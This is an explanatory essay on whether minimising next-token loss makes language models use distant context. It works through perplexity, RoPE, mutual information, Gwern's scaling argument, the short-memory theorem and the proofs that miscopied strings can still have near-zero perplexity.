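# Whether next-token training makes language models use long-range context

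## What a language model's loss measures and what using context means

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text, given the words before it. Developers train a large neural network to do this by adjusting its parameters to minimise the loss, a measure of prediction error averaged over every word of existing text. Many users need the model to use a specific detail from much earlier in a text. For example, an answer about a contract may depend on a definition eighty pages earlier. Researchers disagree about whether minimising the average loss produces that ability.

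Suppose the first page of a novel mentions that the heroine has a brother called Anselm, who then drops out of the story. On page 200 she writes to "her brother Anselm", whose name has not appeared since page 1. A reader who remembers page 1 can predict the word "Anselm", while one who has forgotten it can predict only that some man's name is likely.

### Loss and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens correspond to about 75 English words, so at 300 words a page, about 80,000 tokens separate the two mentions of Anselm. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model by a single task, next-token prediction. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

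During training, a procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next and charges a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to it. With logarithms to base 2 the penalty comes in bits. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and every further halving costs one more. The loss on a text of T tokens is the average penalty:

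loss = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … ]

Here p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) is the probability of the third token given the first two, and the sum continues to the last token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss (2 to the power of the loss, if the loss is in bits), so it gives the same information on a different scale. Lower is better for both.

We can compare a model that uses page 1 to make its predictions with one that does not, assuming that "her", "brother" and "Anselm" are one token each.

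| Token | Probability with page 1 | Penalty | Probability without page 1 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| brother | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Anselm | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/1024 | 10 bits |
| **Loss** | | 2 bits | | 4.3 bits |
| **Perplexity** | | 4 | | about 20 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens.

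The nearest words of context reduce perplexity quickly. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, compares three very simple predictors built from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. On unseen articles, a predictor that ignores all preceding words has a perplexity of 962. Using one preceding word reduces this to 170, and using two reduces it to 109. The first word of context therefore lowers the loss by 2.5 bits per word, and the second lowers it by another 0.6. These predictors are Markov models. A Markov model of order n uses only the last n tokens. Comparisons like this one need a common vocabulary, because splitting the same text into different tokens changes the perplexity.

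### How earlier text reaches a prediction

The context window is the largest stretch of preceding text that a model can take in when it predicts a token. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces its growth from a few dozen tokens in early models to 4,000, then 128,000, then one million and in one case ten million. At page 200 of the novel, a window of 4,000 tokens holds only about the last ten pages, while a window of 128,000 tokens holds everything from the first page on.

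Inside the window, most current models move information between tokens by attention. The network computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token, and two more lists, a key and a value, for every token up to that point. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. A high score for "Anselm" on page 1 would bring information about that name directly to page 200. The calculation doesn't penalize distance itself, but the token on page 1 has to share the total weight with some 80,000 others.

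The scores also contain no information about word order, so designers usually add a position encoding. Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, is the most common kind in open models, according to *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026). It treats each query and key as a set of two-dimensional vectors and rotates each vector by an angle proportional to the token's position, with some vectors rotating faster than others. The product of two rotated vectors depends only on the difference between their angles, so the score reflects how far apart two tokens are, not where they are in the text. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this property as central to many methods for lengthening the window. Another scheme, ALiBi, subtracts from each score an amount that grows with distance, so a model that uses it gives more weight to nearby text even before training.

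Position encoding is also one reason a model's context window doesn't automatically extend to longer texts. If a model has trained only on texts of 8,000 tokens, two tokens 80,000 apart produce combinations of angles that never occurred in training. Liu and colleagues describe this as the first obstacle to longer inputs. The usual remedies compress the new positions into the old range or slow the rotations.

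### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. *K2-V2* (2025) reports pretraining an open model on sequences of 8,192 tokens, about twenty pages of the novel. At that length, a prediction on page 200 cannot depend on page 1, however low the loss.

Context extension comes late in development. The K2-V2 team lengthened the training sequences to 64,000, 128,000 and finally 512,000 tokens, and slowed RoPE's rotations by raising the constant that sets their speed from 0.5 million to 10 million. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that large models most commonly extend context in two steps, to 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens, though Meta's Llama 3 took six. Long documents make up 25 to 30 per cent of the data in the recipes it compares, and the whole stage uses between 20 billion and 800 billion tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used 100 billion, and one of the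 two variants it tested removes RoPE altogether at this stage. These amounts are small compared with the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models. Developers change the documents, their length and the position encoding, but still train on the same average next-token loss.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The August 2026 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* divides it into instruction tuning (more next-token prediction, on examples of requests and good responses), preference alignment, and reinforcement learning on problems with a checkable answer. Reinforcement learning can score a whole answer, so a developer who wants a model to recall Anselm can ask about him and reward the right name. The dispute concerns the earlier next-token training, in which developers don't ask the model such questions.

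### In what sense the objective does not encode long context

Distant text can affect the loss. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) write the loss as a sum with one term for each position, where each term is the expected penalty for a token given all the tokens before it in the window. If page 1 allows a model to raise the probability of "Anselm" from 1/1024 to 1/8, the penalty at that token drops by seven bits, so the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) is pushed in that direction.

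The formula has no term for how much a model's predictions depend on earlier text. Two models that give the same probabilities to the tokens of a text have the same loss on it, even if one computes those probabilities from the whole novel and the other from the last paragraph. The formula also gives every token the same weight, 1/T, so "Anselm" counts no more than "her". For the novel up to page 200, that weight is 1/80,000. Using distant text lowers the loss only by reducing the penalties on particular tokens, and those reductions are averaged over all T tokens.

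Two other features of training limit what the loss measures. In a training sequence of 128,000 tokens, only the last 48,000 have another token 80,000 positions before them. Also, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model is always given the true preceding text during training rather than its own earlier predictions. A model could therefore have a low loss on novels and still fail to keep the brother's name consistent in a novel it generates.

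### Available, used and well used

People often say that a model "has" a long context, which can mean several things. Distant text is available to a model if it lies within the context window. This availability depends only on the model's design, so it doesn't imply that the text affects the model's predictions.

A model uses distant text if its predictions depend on it. Researchers can test this by changing the distant text, keeping the local text fixed and comparing the model's probabilities. For example, they can replace "Anselm" with "Edmund" on page 1 of a novel and check whether "Edmund" becomes more likely on page 200. Correctly predicting "Anselm" in the unaltered book would be weaker evidence, since the novel might have been in the training data or page 198 might have repeated the name. Studies also need to specify how many tokens away counts as "distant". Some researchers set the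 threshold at a few hundred tokens and others at many thousands, so their findings are not interchangeable.

Using text well enough to do a task is an even stronger condition. Suppose reading page 1 raises the model's probability for the correct next token, "Anselm", from 1/1024 to 1/16. The loss on that token falls by six bits, which is a large improvement. But if "John" has a probability of 1/8, a model set to output its most probable token still writes "John".

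More available text can make predictions worse. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, split a model's loss into the loss of an ideal predictor that sees the same amount of text and the actual model's shortfall against that ideal. More text lowers the ideal predictor's loss but also makes that predictor harder to imitate, so they expect the shortfall to grow. They trained six-layer models on 200 million to 750 million tokens of web text and found, for each amount of data, a context length beyond which the loss on unseen text rose again. That length increased with more data. The models and datasets were very small, so these particular lengths can't be used to estimate those for a commercial system. But Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in finished models. On three tasks from RULER, a collection of long-context tests, most of the Qwen3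 models they tried scored best with part of the input hidden.

### Mutual information

The arguments about loss and distant text need a measure of how much there is to gain. Start with entropy, written H: the average penalty of an ideal predictor, one that gives every token its true probability. If local text leaves eight names equally likely for the brother, the entropy is three bits. If page 1 settles the matter, the entropy with page 1 in view is zero. The difference, three bits, is the mutual information between the name and page 1, given the local text. In general, mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one thing saves, on average, in predicting another. For a next token X, local text N and distant text D:

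I(X; D | N) = H(X | N) − H(X | N, D)

Any predictor's expected loss equals the entropy of the next token, given the text available to the predictor, plus a gap that measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the predicted and true probabilities agree, as Riechers and colleagues show position by position. An ideal predictor therefore has loss H(X | N) when given only local text and H(X | N, D) when also given the distant text. Subtracting the second from the first gives the identity above: *for an ideal predictor, the loss saved by adding distant text to local text equals the mutual information between the next token and the distant text, given the local text.* *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) uses the same connection when it treats the mutual information between a word and a representation of its context as the performance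 of the best possible language model.

Mutual information is never negative, so extra context cannot raise an ideal predictor's expected loss. It is also an average, so even if page 1 lowers the loss at "Anselm" by three bits, the figure for the whole novel can be near zero if most tokens are equally predictable without that page.

For a real model, the measured drop in loss from adding distant text is only an estimate of the mutual information. It equals the mutual information plus the model's gap on local text alone, minus its gap on the full text. If the model handles long inputs badly, the estimate is too low and may even be negative. It can also be too high when the model does unusually badly on short inputs. For example, at very short context lengths, one of the three models Shi and colleagues tested, RecurrentGemma-9B, had a much higher loss than the other two, and they left those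 points out of their fit.

All of this applies beyond language. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) poses the problem for any sequence of observations and mentions speech synthesis and financial forecasting alongside text. Riechers and colleagues' derivation holds for any architecture that minimises next-token loss. Researchers have studied the question most in language models, and there are three current views. The first is that a model whose loss is close enough to the minimum must use distant text wherever that text is informative, because the identity implies that it can't save those bits any other way. The second, which draws on Sharan and colleagues, is that a predictor given only recent tokens can come very close to the best average loss. The third is that the loss doesn't determine which of many models with equally good scores training will find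 (underspecification), so context use also depends on the architecture, the data and the optimiser.

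## The case that a low enough loss forces models to use distant text

A model can lower its loss a great deal using local text alone. After that, it can only lower its loss further by improving predictions that local text cannot improve, and some of those depend on text from much earlier. On this view, developers don't need to reward the use of distant text separately, because a model will eventually learn it if they keep lowering the loss.

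The best-known statement of the argument is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer. That year OpenAI released GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict the next token of internet text. GPT-3 could nevertheless translate, add numbers and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its input, and Branwen tried to explain why prediction alone should produce such abilities. His essay is about intelligence in general, and long-range context is one part of it.

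### From letter frequencies to contradictions

Gwern describes training as a series of stages and gives the loss at each in bits per character.

| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Nothing; every possible byte is equally likely | 8 |
| How often each letter and the space occur | about 5 |
| Words, spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
| Which words tend to occur near each other | under 3 |
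| Enough word order for sentences to make sense | about 2 |
| Passages that sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| For comparison: people guessing the next character | about 0.7 |

Gwern's figures for models are illustrations based on watching small character-by-character networks train. The human figure falls within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits that Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 by asking people to guess upcoming characters.

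The order of the stages depends on how often each regularity helps. Letter frequencies help at every character, so a model learns them almost at once. A particular word may not appear in a dozen samples, so vocabulary takes longer. The model then learns associations, such as "Washington" appearing near "Jefferson", and later the grammar that indicates which of them was president after the other. At about two bits per character, Markov models start to fall behind. They can memorise longer and longer strings, but they can't learn to balance brackets and quotation marks.

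From here on, each improvement lowers the average loss very little. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream," where any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" has a loss one bit higher at the pronoun than a model that always gets it right. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character, in line with Gwern's figure of under 0.02.

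Contradictions over a longer range add even less to the loss. A text might describe someone as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead. Gwern estimates that such errors add less than ten-thousandths of a bit per character. One ten-thousandth of a bit per character is one bit every 10,000 characters, or roughly every six pages of a novel. Predicting the brother's name on page 200 saves seven bits once, or about 0.00002 bits per character.

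Gwern thinks these tiny numbers support the argument. He puts the remaining gap between models and people at more than 0.4 bits per character. If each improvement lowers the loss by a ten-thousandth of a bit, closing that gap takes thousands of them, and a model can't get them from better spelling. It has to stop predicting that ice cream in a freezer will melt, keep track of who is alive, and follow an essay towards its conclusion. He writes that "the last bits are deepest" and compares them to the decisions in a person's life. Almost everyone handles millions of everyday actions equally well, but one bad decision can put someone in prison, so a tiny improvement in the average can matter a great deal if it affects the right decisions.

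Gwern also explains why a model shouldn't be able to get all these gains from shortcuts. Networks learn memorised fragments and superficial patterns first, because they are easiest to represent. For example, a table of memorised sums can take up less of a network than a general method of addition. But no table can hold every sum in a collection of text as large as the internet, so with enough data the general method predicts better for its size. Similarly, a model could memorise that the heroine of one novel has a brother called Anselm, but a rule for finding the brother's name earlier in the text works for every novel, including new ones.

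The essay asserts that the remaining gains lie in increasingly distant text, but it doesn't measure how distant. "Janelle" is only about 30 characters before the pronoun, and ten sentences are perhaps 200 tokens. A more recent theoretical paper, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), gives indirect support. It predicts how quickly loss falls as training data grows, using only how fast the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance and how fast the entropy of the next token falls as the preceding context gets longer. The formula has no free parameters, and it closely matched results from two kinds of model trained from scratch on TinyStories (simple short stories) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). If the range of dependencies in a text determines how fast more data lowers the loss, then models are plausibly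 learning to use longer contexts as they train on more data. However, neither dataset resembles a collection of 200-page novels.

Beren, who writes about machine learning from experience training models, has a similar view of how learning proceeds. In *Whence the Fractals in our Stars*, Beren (2026) argues that loss falls smoothly with scale because the frequency of features in natural datasets declines according to a power law, and larger models or longer training runs pick up rarer features. In another 2026 essay, Beren says that correlations between tokens also decline roughly as a power law with distance. Beren infers this partly from the success of position encodings such as ALiBi and RoPE, which build in a similar assumption.

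### What the minimum loss requires

Part of this argument is a mathematical fact, which follows from the definition of mutual information. For a next token X, local text N and distant text D inside the context window,

expected loss without D ≥ H(X | N) = H(X | N, D) + I(X; D | N)

Here H(X | N, D) is the minimum expected loss for a predictor that sees the whole window. A predictor that ignores distant text has an expected loss at least I(X; D | N) above this minimum, where I(X; D | N) is the information that distant text adds to local text. If that quantity is greater than zero, no architecture or amount of training lets such a predictor reach the minimum. So any model whose expected loss is less than I(X; D | N) above the minimum must use distant text.

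The conclusion is even stronger at the minimum loss, because the model's probabilities must then equal the true ones in every context that can occur. If some novels in the training distribution name the brother Edmund on page 1 and others name him Anselm, the model must change its prediction on page 200 to match.

The result has several conditions:

- It concerns expected loss on new text. On a fixed set of training documents, a model could also lower its loss by memorising them.
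- Distant text must contain information that local text lacks. If page 198 repeats the brother's name, page 1 adds almost nothing.
- The model must be able to represent the ideal predictor. Otherwise, the lowest loss it can reach may lie above the theoretical minimum, and the guarantee may never apply.

How close a model's loss must be to the minimum before the model has to use distant text depends on how much that text improves prediction. Suppose that using distant text lowers the total loss on an 80,000-token novel by seven bits on average, all at a single name. A predictor that ignores distant text can then come within 7/80,000, or about 0.00009, bits per token of the minimum. Only a model that gets closer than that has to use distant text.

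Real novels contain many such dependencies, so the guarantee applies at a higher loss but is less specific. Suppose that distant text is worth 1,000 bits per novel. A model whose loss is 0.01 bits per token above the minimum has an excess loss of 800 bits over the novel. Its total loss is therefore at least 200 bits lower than that of the best predictor restricted to local text, so it must use distant text somewhere. The guarantee doesn't determine where, so the model could use distant text about the main plot but none about Anselm.

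The limit argument therefore proves that a model must use distant text if its loss is at or very near the minimum, but not that training reaches a loss that low. A developer can't easily check whether it has, because nobody knows the true entropy of natural text to within a ten-thousandth of a bit.

### Whether training gets near enough

Gwern saw this weakness himself. He calls the argument "logically impeccable" but admits it never convinced him before GPT-3, because it felt too much like a magic trick. Computer scientists already had algorithms, such as AIXI, that solve artificial intelligence in theory but would need impossibly large computers, and he saw no reason to assume that next-token prediction would be more practical.

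He lists several ways it could have failed. The subtle dependencies might be so rare, among so much noise, that learning them would take more text than exists. Models might be far too small to learn more than surface patterns. The architecture might be unable to represent abstractions, so the loss would level off early. Or a model might keep lowering its loss by absorbing more facts and phrases, without ever learning to reason. The last possibility is especially relevant to distant text, because the loss would keep falling while the model's use of context did not improve.

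Gwern answers that GPT-3 worked. Its loss continued to fall roughly as earlier, smaller models had suggested, and it gained new abilities as the loss fell. He knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where those abilities would appear. In his summary of an August 2024 interview, Gwern still describes GPT-3 as the decisive public evidence for the scaling view.

That evidence is weaker for long-range context. The abilities that impressed Gwern, such as arithmetic and translation, need only a short input, and he names GPT-3's narrow context window as a severe limitation. He asks what a much lower loss would bring, "perhaps using wider context windows", and says he doesn't know. His best guess is that GPT-3's prediction error was about twice a human's, and he extrapolates that closing the gap would take about 2.2 million times as much computation. He calls the extrapolation irresponsible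 because he found few human scores to compare with. Even so, it suggests how much computation the last reductions in loss may take if the trend continues unchanged.

Beren defends the objective more strongly, arguing that the next-token loss rewards a model for keeping all the information that helps prediction, and that a model can minimise it only by predicting the next token. By contrast, a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can reach a perfect score while discarding most of each picture. Beren also reports an observation that suggests large models find very small gains. Programming errors sometimes leak a trace of the upcoming text into a model's input. Small models often train normally because they lack the capacity to exploit the leak, but large ones learn to use it and their training collapses, even if only a few bits leak. This is a practitioner's recollection without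 figures, and a leak may help predict many tokens, whereas Anselm's name helps predict only one.

But Beren doesn't think training always reaches the rare features. Learning stops when the model runs out of capacity or data, or when the useful signal in each update becomes too weak compared with the noise. What a model learns before that point depends on what is common in the data. A model trained on ordinary web pages will learn forum styles and celebrity gossip long before it learns advanced mathematics. Developers can help a model learn a rare skill by choosing documents in which that skill is common. If models learn to use distant context in the same way, a low loss on text with few long-range dependencies is poor evidence that they have learned to do so.

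### Whether a lower loss brings new abilities

If the pretraining argument is right, models should gain abilities as their loss falls, and two models with the same loss should have similar abilities. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on tasks with short inputs.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they had been trained on.

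On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, so this threshold is about 3.2 bits per token, or a perplexity of 9. The threshold remained when they measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option on two of the exam datasets. They made this check because critics had suggested that such jumps appear only because a multiple-choice answer counts as right or wrong.

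Harder abilities appeared only at lower losses, as Gwern's account would suggest. But none of the 12 datasets tests whether models use text from thousands of tokens earlier. The closest is RACE, which consists of questions about an article in the input, and scores on it rose smoothly without a threshold. Du and colleagues also trained their own models on the same text, with the same tokenization and architecture. They point out that this average loss differs from the loss on the answer to any particular question.

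*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) comes closer to testing context use. It examines when models learn to resume a sequence that appeared earlier in their input. Larger models learned this after fewer training examples, but in one comparison models of every size learned it at about the same loss. In another, the smallest model learned it at a somewhat higher loss than the others. So recall can also have a loss threshold, at least in models trained on artificial sequences, where recall may account for much more of the loss than it does in a novel.

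*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) casts doubt on how regularly performance improves as loss falls. The paper reanalyses results that Gadre and colleagues had published on 46 tasks. Performance followed a smooth, predictable curve on 18 of them (39 per cent). On the rest, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied noisily or showed no trend.

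The 39 per cent figure doesn't directly contradict Du and colleagues. The meta-analysis counts a task as irregular if models stay at chance and then suddenly improve, but a loss threshold would produce that same pattern. It is harder to reconcile the pretraining argument with tasks on which performance declines as loss falls, or with the meta-analysis's finding that the text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one web collection seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but more slowly when they measured it on computer code.

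A reply came from Apple at the end of 2025. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They predicted accuracy directly from the amount of computation used in training:

−log Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is computation, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. When Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated to larger training runs, this formula had an average error of about 2 per cent. Methods that first predicted a loss and then converted it to accuracy had errors of 6 to 7 per cent.

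The reply suggests that performance is more predictable than the meta-analysis found, but its predictions don't use loss. Loss still tracked accuracy closely in these experiments, and Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors of predictions that use loss to combining two imperfect predictions. Their results also depended on the training data, since models trained only on a general web collection stayed at chance on code and mathematics. All the main experiments used sequences of 4,096 tokens, about ten pages of a novel, so they can't show whether more computation improves the use of text further back than that.

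Averaging the loss may also hide useful information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts performance on 66 tasks from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve fitted to the average loss. The method also differs from the standard one in using earlier scores and not assuming a fixed curve, so the comparison doesn't show how much the individual losses contributed.

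*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim in favour of loss, that it fully captures a model's capability as long as the training data stays the same. Lourie was also lead author of the sceptical meta-analysis. The claim builds on work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with equal loss had equal abilities even when they differed in size, architecture or how they split text into tokens. Lourie and colleagues tested small models with two versions of the same basic architecture on simple tasks, such as school science questions, and again found that models with the same loss performed similarly.

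They state that changing the data breaks the correspondence between loss and ability, and context extension changes the data by adding more long documents. A lower loss on ordinary text therefore can't by itself show that an extended model has become better at using distant text. Lu and colleagues examined the relationship between loss and long-context ability more directly, in a controlled study of context-extension methods.

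## The case that average loss barely registers distant text

Suppose that one token in every 1,000 depends on distant text, and that a model without access to that text has a loss five bits higher on each of those tokens. Its average loss is then 0.005 bits per token higher. If the loss with access is 3 bits per token, a perplexity of 8.00, the loss without it is 3.005 bits, a perplexity of about 8.03.

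An extra five bits of loss on a token means the model gives the correct token 1/32 of the probability it would otherwise have had, for example 1/64 instead of 1/2. If the affected tokens are names, figures or defined terms from earlier in a document, a model that used to get half of them right now gets almost none, while perplexity rises by about a third of one per cent.

The size of the rise depends on how rare such tokens are:

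| Tokens that need distant text | Rise in average loss | Perplexity (8.00 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.5 bits | 11.31 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.05 bits | 8.28 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 bits | 8.03 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 bits | 8.003 |

Small differences in perplexity also arise for other reasons. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021), which introduced ALiBi, reports a perplexity of 18.67 for one baseline model, with a standard deviation of 0.24. That is about 0.018 bits per token, nearly four times the 0.005 bits in the example. A developer who compares models only by perplexity could easily mistake a complete failure to use distant text for ordinary variation.

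People who trust the next-token loss can accept this arithmetic, and Gwern's essay relies on similar numbers. But a small effect on the average doesn't mean a small amount of training signal. If one token in 1,000 needs distant text, a training set of 15 trillion tokens contains 15 billion such tokens, and the optimiser could lower the loss by five bits at each one. The arithmetic therefore doesn't prove that training fails to teach context use, though it does imply that a good average loss is weak evidence of success. The stronger claim, that a predictor with a short memory can come close to the best possible loss, needs a proof.

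### The short-memory theorem

Sharan and colleagues supplied one in *Prediction with a Short Memory*. Let I be the mutual information between everything before a given point in a sequence and everything after it, averaged over all points. This is a larger quantity than the information that distant text gives about a single next token, because it covers the entire future. The best Markov model of order n knows the true probability of each next token given the last n tokens, and nothing else. Its average loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor, which sees the entire past, by at most I/n:

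average extra loss ≤ I / n

The proof takes only a few steps. Cut the sequence into blocks of n tokens. Call the tokens of one block X₁ to Xₙ, and call everything before the block P. The chain rule for mutual information splits what P reveals about the block into one term per token:

I(P; X₁) + I(P; X₂ | X₁) + … + I(P; Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁) = I(P; X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ I

The inequality holds because the block is only part of the future. Each term on the left is how much an ideal predictor's loss at that token would fall if it used P as well as the block so far. A predictor that discards all context at the start of each block therefore has at most I bits more loss than the ideal predictor over the whole block, or I/n per token. A Markov model of order n does at least as well as this predictor, since its window always covers the block so far and part of P. This applies to every block, so the bound holds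 for the average over the sequence.

Intuitively, a token can surprise the model more than it would surprise the ideal predictor only if it carries information about text the model can't see. When "Anselm" appears on page 200, a model without page 1 incurs seven extra bits of loss. The name is then inside its window, so it can predict the next mention with little extra loss. It incurs the large loss again only if the name drops out of the window before it returns. Because the past has only I bits to reveal, the model can't keep incurring large extra losses within one window.

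### A worked case

A hidden Markov model is a simple source of sequences for which I is easy to bound. At every step the source is in one of a fixed number of states, which an observer can't see. The current state alone determines the probabilities of what the source outputs and which state it moves to next. The past can affect the future only through the current state, so past and future can't share more information than it takes to identify that state.

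Identifying one of 1,024 states takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so I is at most 10. A Markov model that sees the last 100 observations therefore has an average extra loss of at most 10/100 = 0.1 bits. If it sees the last 1,000, the limit is 0.01 bits.

The limit doesn't depend on how far apart the related observations are. Sharan and colleagues illustrate this with a source that cycles through its states forever and outputs the same string of zeros and ones each time. With 1,024 states, the string repeats every 1,024 observations, and the source's position at any time determines all later output. But a predictor that has learned the string only has to locate the current position in it, and if the string is random, the last 20 digits are almost always enough to do that.

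They also proved that nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor, since for some hidden Markov models a window much shorter than I/ε observations can't bring the extra loss down to ε. For some sources, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the future must be exponentially longer than I bits, so I doesn't measure how much memory a predictor needs. It is therefore surprising that I alone determines how well a short window can do.

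The theorem makes the limit argument for the pretraining view less reassuring. A predictor restricted to the last n tokens can come within I/n of the minimum loss, and doubling n halves this bound. A loss that guarantees the use of text more than 10,000 tokens back may therefore have to be much closer to the minimum than one that guarantees the use of text more than 100 tokens back.

### When average error is a poor measure

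Sharan and colleagues treat their theorem as a negative result about average error for stories and other long texts, because a model that can't represent any long-range structure can still score well. They argue that the main message of a narrative doesn't lie in any single short segment. Their example is *Sunspring*, a short film whose script came from an earlier kind of neural network. Most of its sentences make sense individually, but the film has no overall plot.

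The paper reaches the opposite conclusion for financial forecasting and for simple language tasks such as recognising printed characters. In these cases, a user does want good predictions on average, whether they come from recent or distant observations. A trader can learn a Markov model and lengthen its window as more data arrives. For hidden Markov models, the paper also guarantees that the trader is unlikely to start in an unusually bad period, as long as trading continues for a whole window.

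The paper suggests two alternatives to average error for when long dependencies matter. A developer could score a model only at selected positions, so that good predictions on easy tokens don't mask errors on hard ones. In language, this would be more like judging a model by its answers to questions. A less drastic option is to score every token but give more credit for less common ones, since average error gives a lot of credit for guessing "the" and "a". However, Sharan and colleagues suspect that their proof would extend to this kind of reweighting. Rarity is also an imperfect guide to distance, because a rare word may be easy to predict from the sentence before it.

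### Limits of the theorem

The theorem is useful only if I is finite and small compared with n. With a window of 4,000 tokens, it guarantees an extra loss of at most 0.005 bits per token only if I is at most 20 bits. Twenty bits can distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to specify one or two names. The two halves of a novel share characters, places, a plot and a style. If they share 10,000 bits, the theorem guarantees only that the extra loss with the same window is at most 2.5 bits per token, which is too weak to be useful.

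For natural text, the shared information also appears to keep growing as the passages get longer, so a single value of I may not suit texts of every length. Short-memory predictors may still do well on text, because I/n is a ceiling and the true extra loss may be far below it. But the theorem alone can't establish that ignoring distant text adds negligible loss in novels or contracts, so researchers have to measure that loss.

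A second limit is that the theorem assumes the Markov model already has the right probabilities. The simplest way to learn them is to count what followed each earlier occurrence of the last n tokens, but the number of possible n-token sequences grows exponentially with n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token sequences, which is about 20 billion times the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1.

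Sharan and colleagues also give evidence that cleverer methods can't always avoid needing so much data. They prove that, for some hidden Markov models, any efficient algorithm needs an amount of data exponential in I/ε to get within ε of the best average loss. The proof assumes that a certain class of logical puzzles is hard to solve, which is an unproven but standard kind of assumption. These are worst cases, and natural text is probably more regular. A neural network can also generalise between similar windows instead of counting each one separately.

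Defenders of the pretraining view could reply that training may not find a short-memory predictor with a near-perfect loss, even if one exists, because copying a name from page 1 might be easier to learn than extracting every last hint from the nearest 4,000 tokens. Which of these a model learns is an empirical question.

### Wrong copies with a loss near zero

The short-memory theorem concerns predictors that can't see distant text, but a model that sees all of it can also get an important detail wrong with almost no effect on its loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a copying task, in which the model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and has to reproduce the string exactly. If the string is 10,000 digits long, each digit of the copy depends on a digit about 10,000 tokens earlier.

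Their proof uses a theorem about transformers, the attention-based networks behind most current language models. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) showed that a small enough change to the input can cause only a small change in the output. More precisely, for any tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ such that changing up to that fraction of the tokens, but not the last one, moves the model's probabilities by no more than ε. The same δ works for inputs of every length.

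This is plausible because all the tokens share the total attention weight, so altering one token among thousands usually has little influence. Altering a token near the beginning is harder to account for, because the tokens just after it have few others to attend to and can pass the change on. Much of Pasten and colleagues' proof goes into controlling this effect.

The result about copying needs four assumptions:

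- The model is a transformer that predicts each token from those before it, and its position encoding is compact, meaning that the numbers describing positions stay within fixed bounds however long the text gets. RoPE qualifies.
- The model always outputs its most probable token.
- For some infinitely long string, the model copies every initial stretch correctly, and gives each correct digit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2.
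- A numerical safeguard keeps every probability above zero, so no single penalty is infinite.

Under these assumptions, for every sufficiently large T, the model miscopies some string of T digits even though its loss on that string is less than −log(1 − γ) + ε. ε can be any positive number, though a smaller ε may require a longer string. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, γ is zero, and the loss on these miscopied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

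Flipping one digit of a string that the model copies correctly produces such a string. The two strings differ in only 1/T of their digits, so for large T the model's probabilities are almost the same for both. The model therefore outputs the original string again and gets the flipped digit wrong. The loss at that digit may be high, but averaging divides it by T.

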